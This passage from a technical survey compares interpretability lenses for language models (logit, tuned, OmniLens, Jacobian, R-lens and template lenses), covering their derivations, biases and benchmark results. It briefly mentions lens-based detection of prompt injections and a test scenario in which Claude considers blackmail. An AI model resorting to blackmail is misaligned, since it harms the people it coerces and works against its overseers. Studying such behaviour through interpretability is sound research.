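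Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, draw a similar boundary. They score attention heads, the units that move information between positions, by how far each head's output points towards the token vector of the correct answer. The score leaves out the final rescaling, the changes that later attention makes to the head's contribution, and the processing in later MLPs. They say a linear lens can correct for the first two, but no linear method can correct for the third. This seems to slightly overstate how well a linear lens can correct for attention, because attention patterns change with the input and a fixed matrix can only capture their average effect.

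In their check on Gemma-3-27B, they replaced the plain output matrix with a tuned lens. The high-scoring heads were still mostly in layers 35 to 60, with two additional ones at layer 11. When they disabled heads in order of score, the corrected ranking did more damage than the original if they disabled many heads, but less if they disabled only a few. The tuned lens approximated the output better but did not reliably identify the heads that mattered most.

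### Translators for a 70-billion-parameter model

A full translator has $d^2$ numbers in its matrix, which becomes expensive in a wide model. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce the cost with a system called OmniLens. It restricts the matrix to the identity plus a correction of rank $r$:

$$A_\ell = I + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BC,$$

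where $C$ compresses the state to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands these back to $d$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The bias remains complete. This let them train 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering the residual stream as well as the inputs and outputs of attention and MLP blocks. The lenses have 509 million parameters in total, where full matrices would have needed about 32 billion.

They measured the loss in accuracy on the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and states of 768 numbers. The table gives divergence from the model's final output in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Agreement is how often the lens and a full-matrix tuned lens have the same top token.

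| Rank | Size relative to full matrix | Divergence, layers 0–3 | Divergence, all layers | Agreement on top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.75 | 1.04 | 47% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 1.34 | 0.80 | 57% |
| 64 | 16.7% | 1.02 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 384 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 79% |

Raising the rank to 64 gives most of the improvement, and Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend that rank as the default. Early layers are the hardest to translate. At rank 64, the lens agreed with the full-matrix lens on 57 per cent of top tokens at layer 0 and 89 per cent at the last layer. The full-matrix lens was itself furthest from the model's output in the early layers, so a bigger matrix doesn't solve the problem. Training shortcuts also do the most harm there. When Pettyjohn and colleagues saved memory by comparing only the model's 512 most probable tokens, the divergence rose from 1.02 to 1.63 in the first four layers,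 but only from 0.043 to 0.050 at the last layer.

The rank-384 lens in the last row of the table has as many parameters as the full-matrix lens and an almost identical average divergence (0.539 against 0.543), yet their top tokens differed about a fifth of the time. Two translators can therefore score equally well on the measure used to train them and still give a researcher different words to interpret. The matrices themselves may also have little in common. Cutting a trained full matrix down to rank 64 raised its divergence at the last layer by 54 per cent, but training at rank 64 from the start came within 7 per cent of the full version. The matrix only has to work on states that the model produces, and only differences that affect the output matrix's result matter, so it is a poor guide to how the model's coordinates rotate from one layer to the next.

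The choice of lens barely affects the results of some analyses. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can explain closed ones, reports no significant difference when its layer-by-layer analysis is repeated with tuned lenses on 100 prompts. This check was exploratory and used a single training run.

### What the translator contributes by itself

A readout can have no bias at all and still ignore the text completely. For any fixed distribution $q$ that a lens might give at every position,

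$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is the bias that Belrose and colleagues measure. The best fixed answer is therefore $\bar p$, the model's average output, which ranks common words such as "the" near the top. Its bias is zero, and it would also have a much lower perplexity than a readout full of nonsense. A large bias shows that something is wrong with the logit lens, but removing it doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the state.

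Something close to this happened in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses layer by layer. In the first third of the model, the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens assign to the same token had an average cosine of about 0.9, yet their readouts differed greatly. The difference almost vanished when the researchers removed the learned bias. The tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and the whole gain in prediction came from the bias, so they concluded that the lens was ignoring its input. The hidden state still enters the calculation, but in these layers the translator only adds to the logit lens an offset for each vocabulary token, which is the same for every prompt.

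The finding may not hold for every model. In the first third of the smallest GPT-2, the divergence falls from 1.75 to 0.93 as the rank rises. All the lenses in the table above have a full bias vector, so this improvement must come from the matrix, whose contribution depends on the input. That contribution could still be shallow, since a matrix applied to an early state can learn which word tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", before the model itself has computed that prediction.

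The translator's bias makes it harder to tell what models do in their early layers. Using the tuned lens, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds that frequent words top the early layers' lists, and interprets them as statistical guesses the model makes before it has enough context. The same lists would appear if the early state contained no guess and the bias supplied the frequent words. A useful control would be to feed the lens each early layer's average state and see which words still top the list.

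A translator can also make meaningless vectors look meaningful. In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues read the weights of a small Pythia model as lists of words and scored each list by how similar its words were to one another. For one set of MLP weights, real vectors scored 0.080 with the logit lens and randomly shuffled ones scored 0.069. The tuned lens raised these scores to 0.163 and 0.153, so the shuffled vectors improved at least as much as the real ones. Belrose and colleagues point out that a comparison without random vectors would have greatly exaggerated the tuned lens's benefit.

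*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a different problem in the middle layers, where the tuned lens can skip ahead to the model's output. On the question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is Mars, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards. "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, and only in some layers. On a protein sequence, the top entry was the next letter, and on a line of poetry it was white space. The tuned lens also did worse than the logit lens in tests of recovering known intermediate concepts.

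The training objective explains this behaviour. Training the lens to match the model's own output keeps it from learning to predict answers the model never reaches, but it can still learn to predict answers the model reaches only in later layers. If an early state indicates that the question is about a planet's colour, "red" is a likely answer, so the translator scores better by predicting "red" than "Mars". The erasure tests wouldn't detect this, because removing that information from the state would disrupt both the lens's shortcut and the model's longer route to the same answer. The effects would correlate whether or not the lens had skipped a step. Barez and colleagues count this among the method's basic limitations, since the learned maps may hide the intermediate steps.

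Defenders can answer that the tuned lens is meant to predict the output. Belrose and colleagues treat each layer as a small revision of a running prediction, and they have some evidence for this. For every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the update pointed at least slightly in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error 95 per cent of the time or more. Deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected performance. On this view, it makes sense to measure what output can already be predicted from a layer, and on Sonnet 4.5 the tuned lens predicted the output better than either rival at every depth. Pettyjohn and colleagues regard predictive lenses and the J-lens as complementary for the same reason.

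The measurement has uses that don't depend on intermediate steps. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing. On all 11 tasks tested, questions that took more layers tended to be ones the model had learned later in training. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of the tasks. The researchers also used the sequence of predictions to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input.

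The reply is convincing if the researcher is asking how early the output becomes predictable. It doesn't show that the model has computed "red" by the layer where "red" first appears, because the translator may compute that answer at an earlier layer than the model does. A clear signal in the lens doesn't identify the best place to intervene, either. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked six types of component by how much toxic language the lenses revealed in each and by how much editing each one reduced toxicity. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. With only six types, this is weak evidence of a true inverse relation, but MLP outputs showed the least toxicity through the lens and gave the largest reduction when edited.

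## The case for reading a state by its effect on later words

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They build each layer's matrix by measuring how small changes to a state alter what the model goes on to produce. If strengthening a direction at layer 30 generally makes the model more likely to write "spider", there or later in the text, that direction counts towards "spider". The J-lens involves none of the training that leads the tuned lens to skip ahead to the answer.

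### From one derivative to a lens

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives for a function with several inputs and outputs. It has one row per output and one column per input. Suppose the later layers turn a state $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(h_1h_2,\; 3h_2)$. The Jacobian is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_2 & h_1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the state (1, 2), raising $h_1$ by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. At (1, −2), the same step lowers the first output by 0.2. A Jacobian thus describes a function only near the state where it is evaluated. Averaging the Jacobians at these two states cancels the effect of $h_1$ but keeps the effects of $h_2$.

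In a transformer, a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the later layers to the final state at the same position, and attention carries it to the final states at later positions. Each pair of positions has its own Jacobian, and its values depend on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to put a concept into words with the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. They average to keep the first. With $h_{L,s}$ for the final state at position $s$, the lens matrix is

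$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where the average runs over prompts, over source positions $t$, and over every position $s$ from $t$ onwards.

Their corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. For each sequence, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Run the model once and store the states at every layer and position.
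2. Pick one coordinate of the final state, set its gradient to 1 at every position, and backpropagate. This gives the effect of each earlier state on the sum of that coordinate over all positions. Positions before the source add nothing, because attention only looks backwards.
3. Average these gradients over the source positions. The result is one row of the matrix, and a single backward pass yields that row for every layer.
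4. Repeat for each remaining coordinate.

Averaging the matrices over all sequences gives $J_\ell$. Step 2 sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. This changes the overall scale, but the final normalization removes that difference. Summing also gives early source positions more weight than a separate average for each source would, because more text follows them.

The number of backward passes equals the number of sequences times the width of the state. Qwen3.6-27B's states have 5,120 coordinates, so 25 sequences require 128,000 backward passes, though these run in batches. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda reports fitting a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour, using four sequences and eight GPUs.

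Reading a state then takes one multiplication by $J_\ell$, followed by the model's usual last steps. The fitting never compares a readout with the model's prediction or uses information about which words are correct. The top tokens are those that the state would push the model towards producing, on average over many contexts.

### A hidden whitening step

Anisotropy is a problem for any method that infers directions from correlations. If two coordinates of the states rise and fall together, both will correlate with a later word, even if the later layers use only one of them. A derivative avoids this problem because it measures the effect of changing one coordinate while holding the other fixed. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, describes the same advantage in terms of covariance.

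Gurnee and colleagues mention the connection in an appendix, and Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work it out in full. Let the states $h$ have mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and probability density $p$, and let $y = f(h)$ be the average present and later final state. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to the density:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right] = -\int f_i(h)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_i(h)\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_j}\right].$$

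This requires $f$ to be smooth and not to grow too fast, but it holds for many distributions. If the states are Gaussian, the gradient of $\log p$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\big]\,\Sigma^{-1} = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression of $y$ on $h$. The covariances use centred states, and the inverse covariance acts as a whitening step, shrinking high-variance directions of the states relative to low-variance ones.

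Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose the states have mean zero and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is 9 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and only 1 at right angles to it. Let the output be $y = h_1^3$, so that the later layers ignore $h_2$ completely. The covariance of $y$ with the two coordinates is (75, 60), which points 39 degrees away from the first axis. A dictionary built from raw correlations would therefore give $h_2$ a large share of the word's direction. Multiplying by the inverse covariance repairs this:

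$$\tfrac{1}{9}\,(75\cdot 5 - 60\cdot 4,\;\; -75\cdot 4 + 60\cdot 5) = (15,\, 0).$$

Direct differentiation gives the same answer, because the average of $3h_1^2$ is 15 and the derivative with respect to $h_2$ is zero.

This whitening changes the lens's directions but not the state itself. In the example, the lens scores a state by $15h_1$, and 90 per cent of the variance of $h_1$ still comes from the shared diagonal direction. The J-lens doesn't subtract the mean of the states either. The regression predicts $\mathbb{E}[y] + J(h-\mu)$, while the lens computes $Jh$, so every readout includes the same vector $J\mu$. This vector can raise some tokens' scores whatever the text is about, even though the J-lens has no learned bias.

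### Heavy tails

Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, not least because of their outlier dimensions and massive activations. Yan and colleagues write the gradient of the log density as its Gaussian part plus a remainder $r(h)$, which gives an exact expression for the gap:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\Sigma^{-1} - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f)\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

The gap can be large even for a simple function. Suppose that 99 per cent of the values of a coordinate follow a normal distribution with variance 1, while the other 1 per cent sit at 100 or −100 in equal numbers. The later layers pass on the value unchanged but cap it at 10 in either direction. The slope is 1 for ordinary values and 0 for the extreme ones, so the average derivative is 0.99. The regression slope is

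$$\frac{0.99\cdot 1 + 0.01\cdot 10\cdot 100}{0.99\cdot 1 + 0.01\cdot 100^2} \approx 0.11.$$

One value in a hundred determines the regression almost by itself. The average derivative describes the other ninety-nine.

On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues compared their theoretical error with the measured one at each layer. They separated the error due to non-Gaussian states from the error due to curvature, which no straight line can capture. Both shrank as the source layer came closer to the target layer, which they say explains why the J-lens fails in early layers. Their formula for the total error adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between two matrices, but these have different units. The error from using a wrong slope also depends on how much the states vary in each direction, so the second term should be $\mathrm{tr}(E\Sigma E^\top)$, where $E$ is the difference between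 the two slopes.

The trend is still plausible, since a single matrix has to approximate more computation at early layers. But distance from the regression slope isn't a defect in itself. In the example with the cap, the average derivative describes ordinary states better than the slope does. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object more broadly that the Gaussian form of Stein's lemma is a poor foundation for a theory of transformers, because outlier features and massive activations badly violate its assumption.

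### Why it behaves differently from the tuned lens

The J-lens doesn't skip ahead to the answer the way the tuned lens does, which is surprising if the average Jacobian approximates a regression slope. Nanda's explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Regression predicts what the last layer will probably contain, given that the model is now in a context about basketball, so it includes associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures what the model would be more likely to say if the basketball direction became very slightly stronger. Such a small change can't switch the later nonlinear parts into a different mode, so the extra associations don't appear.

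The Gaussian derivation seems to contradict this. The function $h_1^3$ is strongly nonlinear, yet the average derivative and the regression slope agree exactly. Nonlinearity alone therefore can't make the two methods disagree, but it can when the states are non-Gaussian in a particular way. For example, suppose a concept is absent from 99 per cent of states and present at strength 1 in the rest, with slight noise around both values. A later layer adds an associated word whenever the strength exceeds 0.5. Almost no state lies near the threshold, so the average derivative is practically zero, whereas the regression slope is close to 1. This is Nanda's argument in its simplest form, and it depends on the same departure from Gaussian states that Yan and colleagues count as bias.

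The methods also treat the rest of the text differently. Suppose a later state is $y = h + c$, where $c$ is information held at another position, and that $h$ and $c$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1, because it holds $c$ fixed. The slope from regressing $y$ on $h$ is 1.8, because a high $h$ usually comes with a high $c$. This gap appears even when all the variables are Gaussian. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that the output depends on more than the one state, but Yan and colleagues write $y$ as a function of $h$ alone in their derivation.

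Nanda also describes the tuned lens as linear regression between hidden states, but that description better fits the method in *Jump to Conclusions*. The tuned lens is trained to match probability distributions, so even if the states were Gaussian, there would be no reason to expect it to learn the least-squares slope.

| | Tuned lens | Least-squares map | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the matrix | Smallest divergence from the model's output distribution | Smallest squared error in a later state | Average of local derivatives |
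| Target position | Same position | Usually the same position | Same and later positions |
| Rest of the text | Varies along with the state | Varies along with the state | Held fixed |
| Constant term | Learned | Optional | None |

The target may matter as much as the derivative. Earlier research on factual recall suggests that in the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan". A tuned lens would probably not rank "basketball" highly there, because it is unlikely to be the next word. But it is likely to appear a little later, and the J-lens takes later words into account. Gurnee and colleagues also tried versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position. In Nanda's reading of their results, these did only slightly better than the logit lens on the quantitative tests, although the researchers found them clearer by eye in some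 middle layers. A regression onto the average of the final-layer states at later positions would show how much of the J-lens's advantage comes from the target alone.

### What survives the averaging

A direction with a strong effect in every context can still vanish from $J_\ell$, as $h_1$ did in the first example. Ostrow and colleagues give an exact account of what remains. Let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ for a target $\tau$ tokens later, and let $G_c$ be its average over $\tau$. For any direction $v$ of length one,

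$$\|Jv\| = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K(c,\tau)v\|}_{\text{magnitude}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_cv\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K(c,\tau)v\|}}_{\text{lag coherence}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_c G_cv\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_cv\|}}_{\text{context coherence}}.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds however the states are distributed. Magnitude measures how large an effect a nudge along $v$ has. Lag coherence is high if the effect is similar from one later token to the next, as one would expect for a document's topic but not for a word's grammatical class. Context coherence is high if the nudge has the same effect in different texts. If the nudge produces (1, 0) in one text and (0, 1) in another, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and context coherence is 0.71. If the two effects are opposite, context coherence is zero.

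None of the three factors depends on the variance of the states along $v$. A coordinate with enormous variance therefore gets no extra weight in the matrix, and a direction with hardly any variance can rank first. In this respect the J-lens differs from methods such as principal component analysis, which find the directions of greatest variance. An extreme coordinate can still affect the readout because the lens multiplies the matrix by the full state.

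Ostrow and colleagues tested the account on four open language models. The leading directions of the J-lens had the highest magnitude and coherence, and all three factors declined steadily down the ranking. Directions from principal component analysis and two other methods showed a much less orderly pattern. They also trained small two-layer transformers to track three hidden variables and varied one factor at a time. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them by persistence in every training run. When they differed in lag coherence, it ranked them correctly in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

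The tests on language models used one dataset, one layer halfway through each model and one range of distances. The theory also leaves out the effect on the present position, which the original lens includes. But it suggests that weighting each distance $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ can recover information the average loses. This gives a family of lenses, one for each $\omega$. Setting $\omega$ to zero gives the ordinary average, while larger values pick out effects that change quickly from token to token. In the small transformers, the adjusted lenses found the faster-changing variables, as predicted.

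### Which positions to include

Since the Jacobians enter the average at their full size, a few large ones can dominate it. To prevent this, Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out positions with unusually long hidden states, the first few positions of each sequence, or whole prompts with unusually large Jacobians. They also tried replacing the mean with the median. These changes made little difference on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It helped slightly to stop at the second-to-last layer, as their default lens for that model does, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

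Later implementations kept some of these precautions. The reference code skips the first 16 positions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that it does so because they act as attention sinks, which draw attention regardless of their content. Nanda skipped only the first four, whose state vectors were unusually long. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* (2026), a collection of ready-made lenses for eight models, also skips the first four and averages over 25 prompts.

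Yan and colleagues instead kept the largest effects. They measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions, which they call its energy, and found that a small minority of pairs held most of the total energy. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that influenced much of the later text or were influenced by many earlier positions. The researchers rebuilt the Qwen3-8B lens from only the highest-energy pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens.

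| Pairs kept | Average number of appearances |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Top 50% | 18.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 |

The improvement came mostly from some tasks, such as prompts in other languages, where the count rose from 40 to 48. The count stayed about the same on questions that require several steps of reasoning. A lens can also get a higher count by repeating the right word in more places, including places where the model might not be using it. Keeping only each position's effect on itself lowered the count, and so did removing only that effect.

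A state with a large norm need not have a large Jacobian. Each later attention or MLP block first divides the state by its size, so a small change to such a state has little influence on what the block computes. Skipping positions with massive activations and favouring high-energy pairs may therefore exclude some of the same material, even though discarding prompts with large Jacobians seems to conflict with keeping pairs with large ones.

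The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines Jacobians more deliberately. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the method as sorting each layer's states into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobians within each cluster, and combining the eight matrices with weights that may be negative. The weights are fitted on questions with a known intermediate step, so that the lens reads out that step. The lens therefore depends on labelled examples of good readouts, which loses part of the original appeal.

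### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens readouts are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may hold little that the model could put into words, or that they may hold such content in a form that an average over so many later layers fails to capture. Their measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers found that the lens's token directions occupy a low-rank subspace in early layers and are almost at right angles to those of the logit lens. The average cosine between the two sets rises from near zero to about 0.7 between about 38 and 58 per cent of the model's depth. Ostrow and colleagues show that each token's direction is a weighted mixture of the same underlying directions $v_i$, with larger weights for those whose effects survive the averaging. If only a few survive, thousands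 of token directions are made mostly from those few, so a small error in the state can raise the scores of many unrelated words together.

The R-lens attempts to reduce the noise by changing the backward pass. It borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the model's forward computation stays identical and only the gradients differ. The first rule concerns normalization. Without the gain, RMSNorm has the derivative

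$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right).$$

The second term appears because the denominator depends on $x$. It removes any change along $x$, since making a state longer doesn't alter its normalized version. The R-lens detaches the denominator, treating it as a constant, so the second term disappears.

The second rule applies to SiLU, a function in the MLP that multiplies a number $z$ by $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The R-lens replaces SiLU's true derivative with $\sigma(z)$. At $z=-2$, the true derivative is −0.09 and the replacement is 0.12, so the two have opposite signs. The third rule applies where the MLP multiplies two signals, and it halves the gradient to each.

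Under these rules, multiplying each operation's input by its coefficient gives the actual output: $x/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ for normalization, $z\sigma(z)$ for SiLU, and $\tfrac12 ba + \tfrac12 ab = ab$ for the product. The ordinary J-lens averages slopes at the current state, while the R-lens averages something closer to the ratio of output to input, except in attention, which the rules don't change. The ratio suits a lens that multiplies its matrix by the whole state rather than by a small change to it. However, the R-lens no longer measures the model's true sensitivity. It may also let more of the shared direction through, because when states point in similar directions, the term it drops would have removed most of that direction from each normalized copy.

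The R-lens's clearer early readouts suggest that at least some of the noise comes from the averaging method. For two models that route tokens among specialized subnetworks, the collection adds further rules, which its creators chose by testing which variant gave the best readouts. Part of the improvement on those models may come from that selection.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows that the ordinary J-lens can work in early layers under some conditions. An adapter feeds images to a language model as hidden states, and the test is whether "dog" outranks "cat" on patches that show a dog, after correcting for how often it does so on patches that show a cat. In the main model, the J-lens separated the two from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and it wrongly ranked "dog" above "cat" on pictures of cats until about layer 45. The result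 did not carry over to Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, where the logit lens did better in late layers. In two small GPT-2 models, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found almost no layer where the J-lens did better. An adapter trained through the language model's output may also learn to write along directions that affect later words, which would make its states unusually easy to read with the J-lens.

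### One vector per token

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it can only show concepts that have a token of their own. In a test where Claude considers blackmail, the top entries include the fragments "black" and "ext". The word list also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or several. The visible concepts also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda found that one meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear when the model processed an ambiguous sentence. An English vocabulary may have no single token for that idea, even if the model represents it.

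Derivatives don't extend easily to longer words, because the probability of the second fragment depends on the model having already produced the first. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built the template lens from examples. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that end just before each word would naturally appear. Averaging the hidden states at the end of these passages gives a vector $\mu_w$ for each word at each layer. They then subtract the overall mean and whiten:

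$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. Here the whitening is an explicit step. With the two-dimensional covariance matrix from before and $\lambda$ set to zero, a word whose average state differs from the mean by (2, 1) gets the direction (0.67, −0.33). Its contexts raise both coordinates, but the second rises by less than the first would lead one to expect, so a high second coordinate counts against the word.

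Stein's lemma links the template lens to the J-lens if $f$ is the probability that the word comes next. The same objections about non-Gaussian states and other positions apply. The template lens treats "blackmail" as one entry, and its success rate stays roughly constant as words get longer, while the J-lens's drops sharply. However, the template lens requires a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and someone has to choose the words in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a version for Qwen3.6-27B that has 13,174 entries and ranks them by cosine, which ignores the lengths of the whitened vectors.

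Gong and colleagues avoid the fixed list with their Concept Lens, which takes promising first tokens from the J-lens and has the model complete them into phrases. It then places each phrase in a standard prompt, subtracts the usual state at each position of that prompt, and compares the remainder with the state under study. To check these vectors, they split ordinary words such as "airport" into two tokens and looked for the closest match among 500 known J-lens directions. The correct word came first at least 98 per cent of the time in all five models tested. When the full method failed on harder prompts, it was often mainly because the right phrase was not among the candidates.

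The template lens is built from correlations, so it sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. At the last layer, it predicts the next word less reliably than the J-lens does, and the word the model produced was among its top ten only 67 per cent of the time. A small set of words also ranked near the top on many transcripts to which they had no apparent connection, even though the method had subtracted the mean and whitened the directions. Gurnee and colleagues deleted these words from the list.

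## Whether the shared direction of embeddings biases the readout

If all the hidden states of a layer share a direction, a token whose vector points the same way scores well on every input. This may be why the template lens kept ranking the same few unrelated words near the top. Researchers often cite anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to share a direction, as a reason to distrust word lists from middle layers. In a dot-product readout, a direction shared by all hidden states can distort these lists, but one shared by all token vectors does not. In a cosine readout, either can distort them.

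### What cancels and what remains

Let $z$ be a hidden state from some layer after the final normalization, with gain and bias included. Averaging $z$ over many inputs gives the layer mean $\bar z$, and averaging the token vectors over the vocabulary gives the token mean $\bar u$. Write $z = \bar z + \tilde z$ and $u_w = \bar u + \tilde u_w$, where the tildes mark what is left after subtracting the mean. The logit of token $w$ then has three parts:

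$$u_w\cdot z = \underbrace{\bar u\cdot z}_{\text{shared term}} + \underbrace{\tilde u_w\cdot \bar z}_{\text{per-token offset}} + \underbrace{\tilde u_w\cdot \tilde z}_{\text{input term}}.$$

The shared term adds the same amount to every token's logit, so it cannot change the tokens' ranking, and softmax cancels it. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) use this in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* to keep logits from growing out of control during training. They note that the shared term equals the average logit over the vocabulary, and that subtracting the mean vector $\bar u$ from every token vector leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged.

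The per-token offset is the same for every input but differs between tokens, so softmax doesn't cancel it. Only the input term depends on both the token and the text, and it averages to zero over inputs.

Take a model with four tokens, "tiger" (4, 3, 0), "violin" (4, −3, 0), "rust" (4, 0, 1) and "moss" (4, 0, −1). The token mean is (4, 0, 0). Two equally common inputs, one about tigers and one about violins, give the normalized states (4, 1, 4) and (4, −1, 4), so the layer mean is (4, 0, 4). The input about tigers gets these scores:

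| Token | Shared term | Per-token offset | Input term | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rust | 16 | 4 | 0 | **20** |
| tiger | 16 | 0 | **3** | 19 |
| violin | 16 | 0 | −3 | 13 |
| moss | 16 | −4 | 0 | 12 |

"Rust" ranks first on both the tiger and violin inputs, although "tiger" and "violin" swap scores between them. Raising the shared term from 16 to 1,600 would not change either ranking. Without the offset, each input's own word would rank first.

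At the last layer, the offset sets the tokens' baseline scores and is a necessary part of the prediction. At an earlier layer, the logit lens computes the offset from that layer's mean, which later layers would normally have changed before the model scored any tokens. The bias of 4 to 5 bits that Belrose and colleagues measured in GPT-Neo-2.7B suggests the resulting offsets can be badly wrong. The tuned lens's learned bias term replaces them with offsets closer to those of the final output.

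The split also shows which comparisons the shared term and the offsets affect. When one token's logit is compared across two prompts, its offset cancels, but the shared term does not because it depends on $z$. The gap between two tokens' logits in a single prompt has no shared term but still includes their offsets. The difference in that gap between two prompts contains neither. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* corrected its comparison of "dog" and "cat" in much this way.

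### How much direction the states share

Suppose every state has length one and two random states have an average cosine of $c$. The layer mean, which is the part all states share, then has length $\sqrt{c}$. Subtracting it from a state leaves an individual part with a typical length of $\sqrt{1-c}$. The shared part is half as long as the individual part at $c = 0.2$, 2.4 times as long at $c = 0.85$, and about ten times as long at $c = 0.99$. If a token vector aligned equally well with both parts, the ratio of its offset to its input term would equal the ratio of these lengths.

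In many current models, the average cosine similarity between hidden states is high. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured five families of open models (BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and XGLM) and found averages above 0.85 at mid-depth, except in XGLM-4.5B, where the average dips to 0.57 in the middle of the network. Some layers of OPT and Qwen3 reach 0.99 or more. In the four families other than XGLM, the cosine rises quickly after the input, stays high for most of the depth and drops sharply over the last two layers. The output matrix therefore normally receives states that are much less similar to one another than the mid-depth states a lens feeds it.

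*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts and reports an average cosine of about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 for Pythia, with little change across the layers. Earlier work on Llama had found that cosines rise with depth, but it compared states from the same prompt, which draw on the same tokens and should become more alike anyway. If many pairs in a sample come from one text, similarity due to a shared topic can therefore be mistaken for a shared direction.

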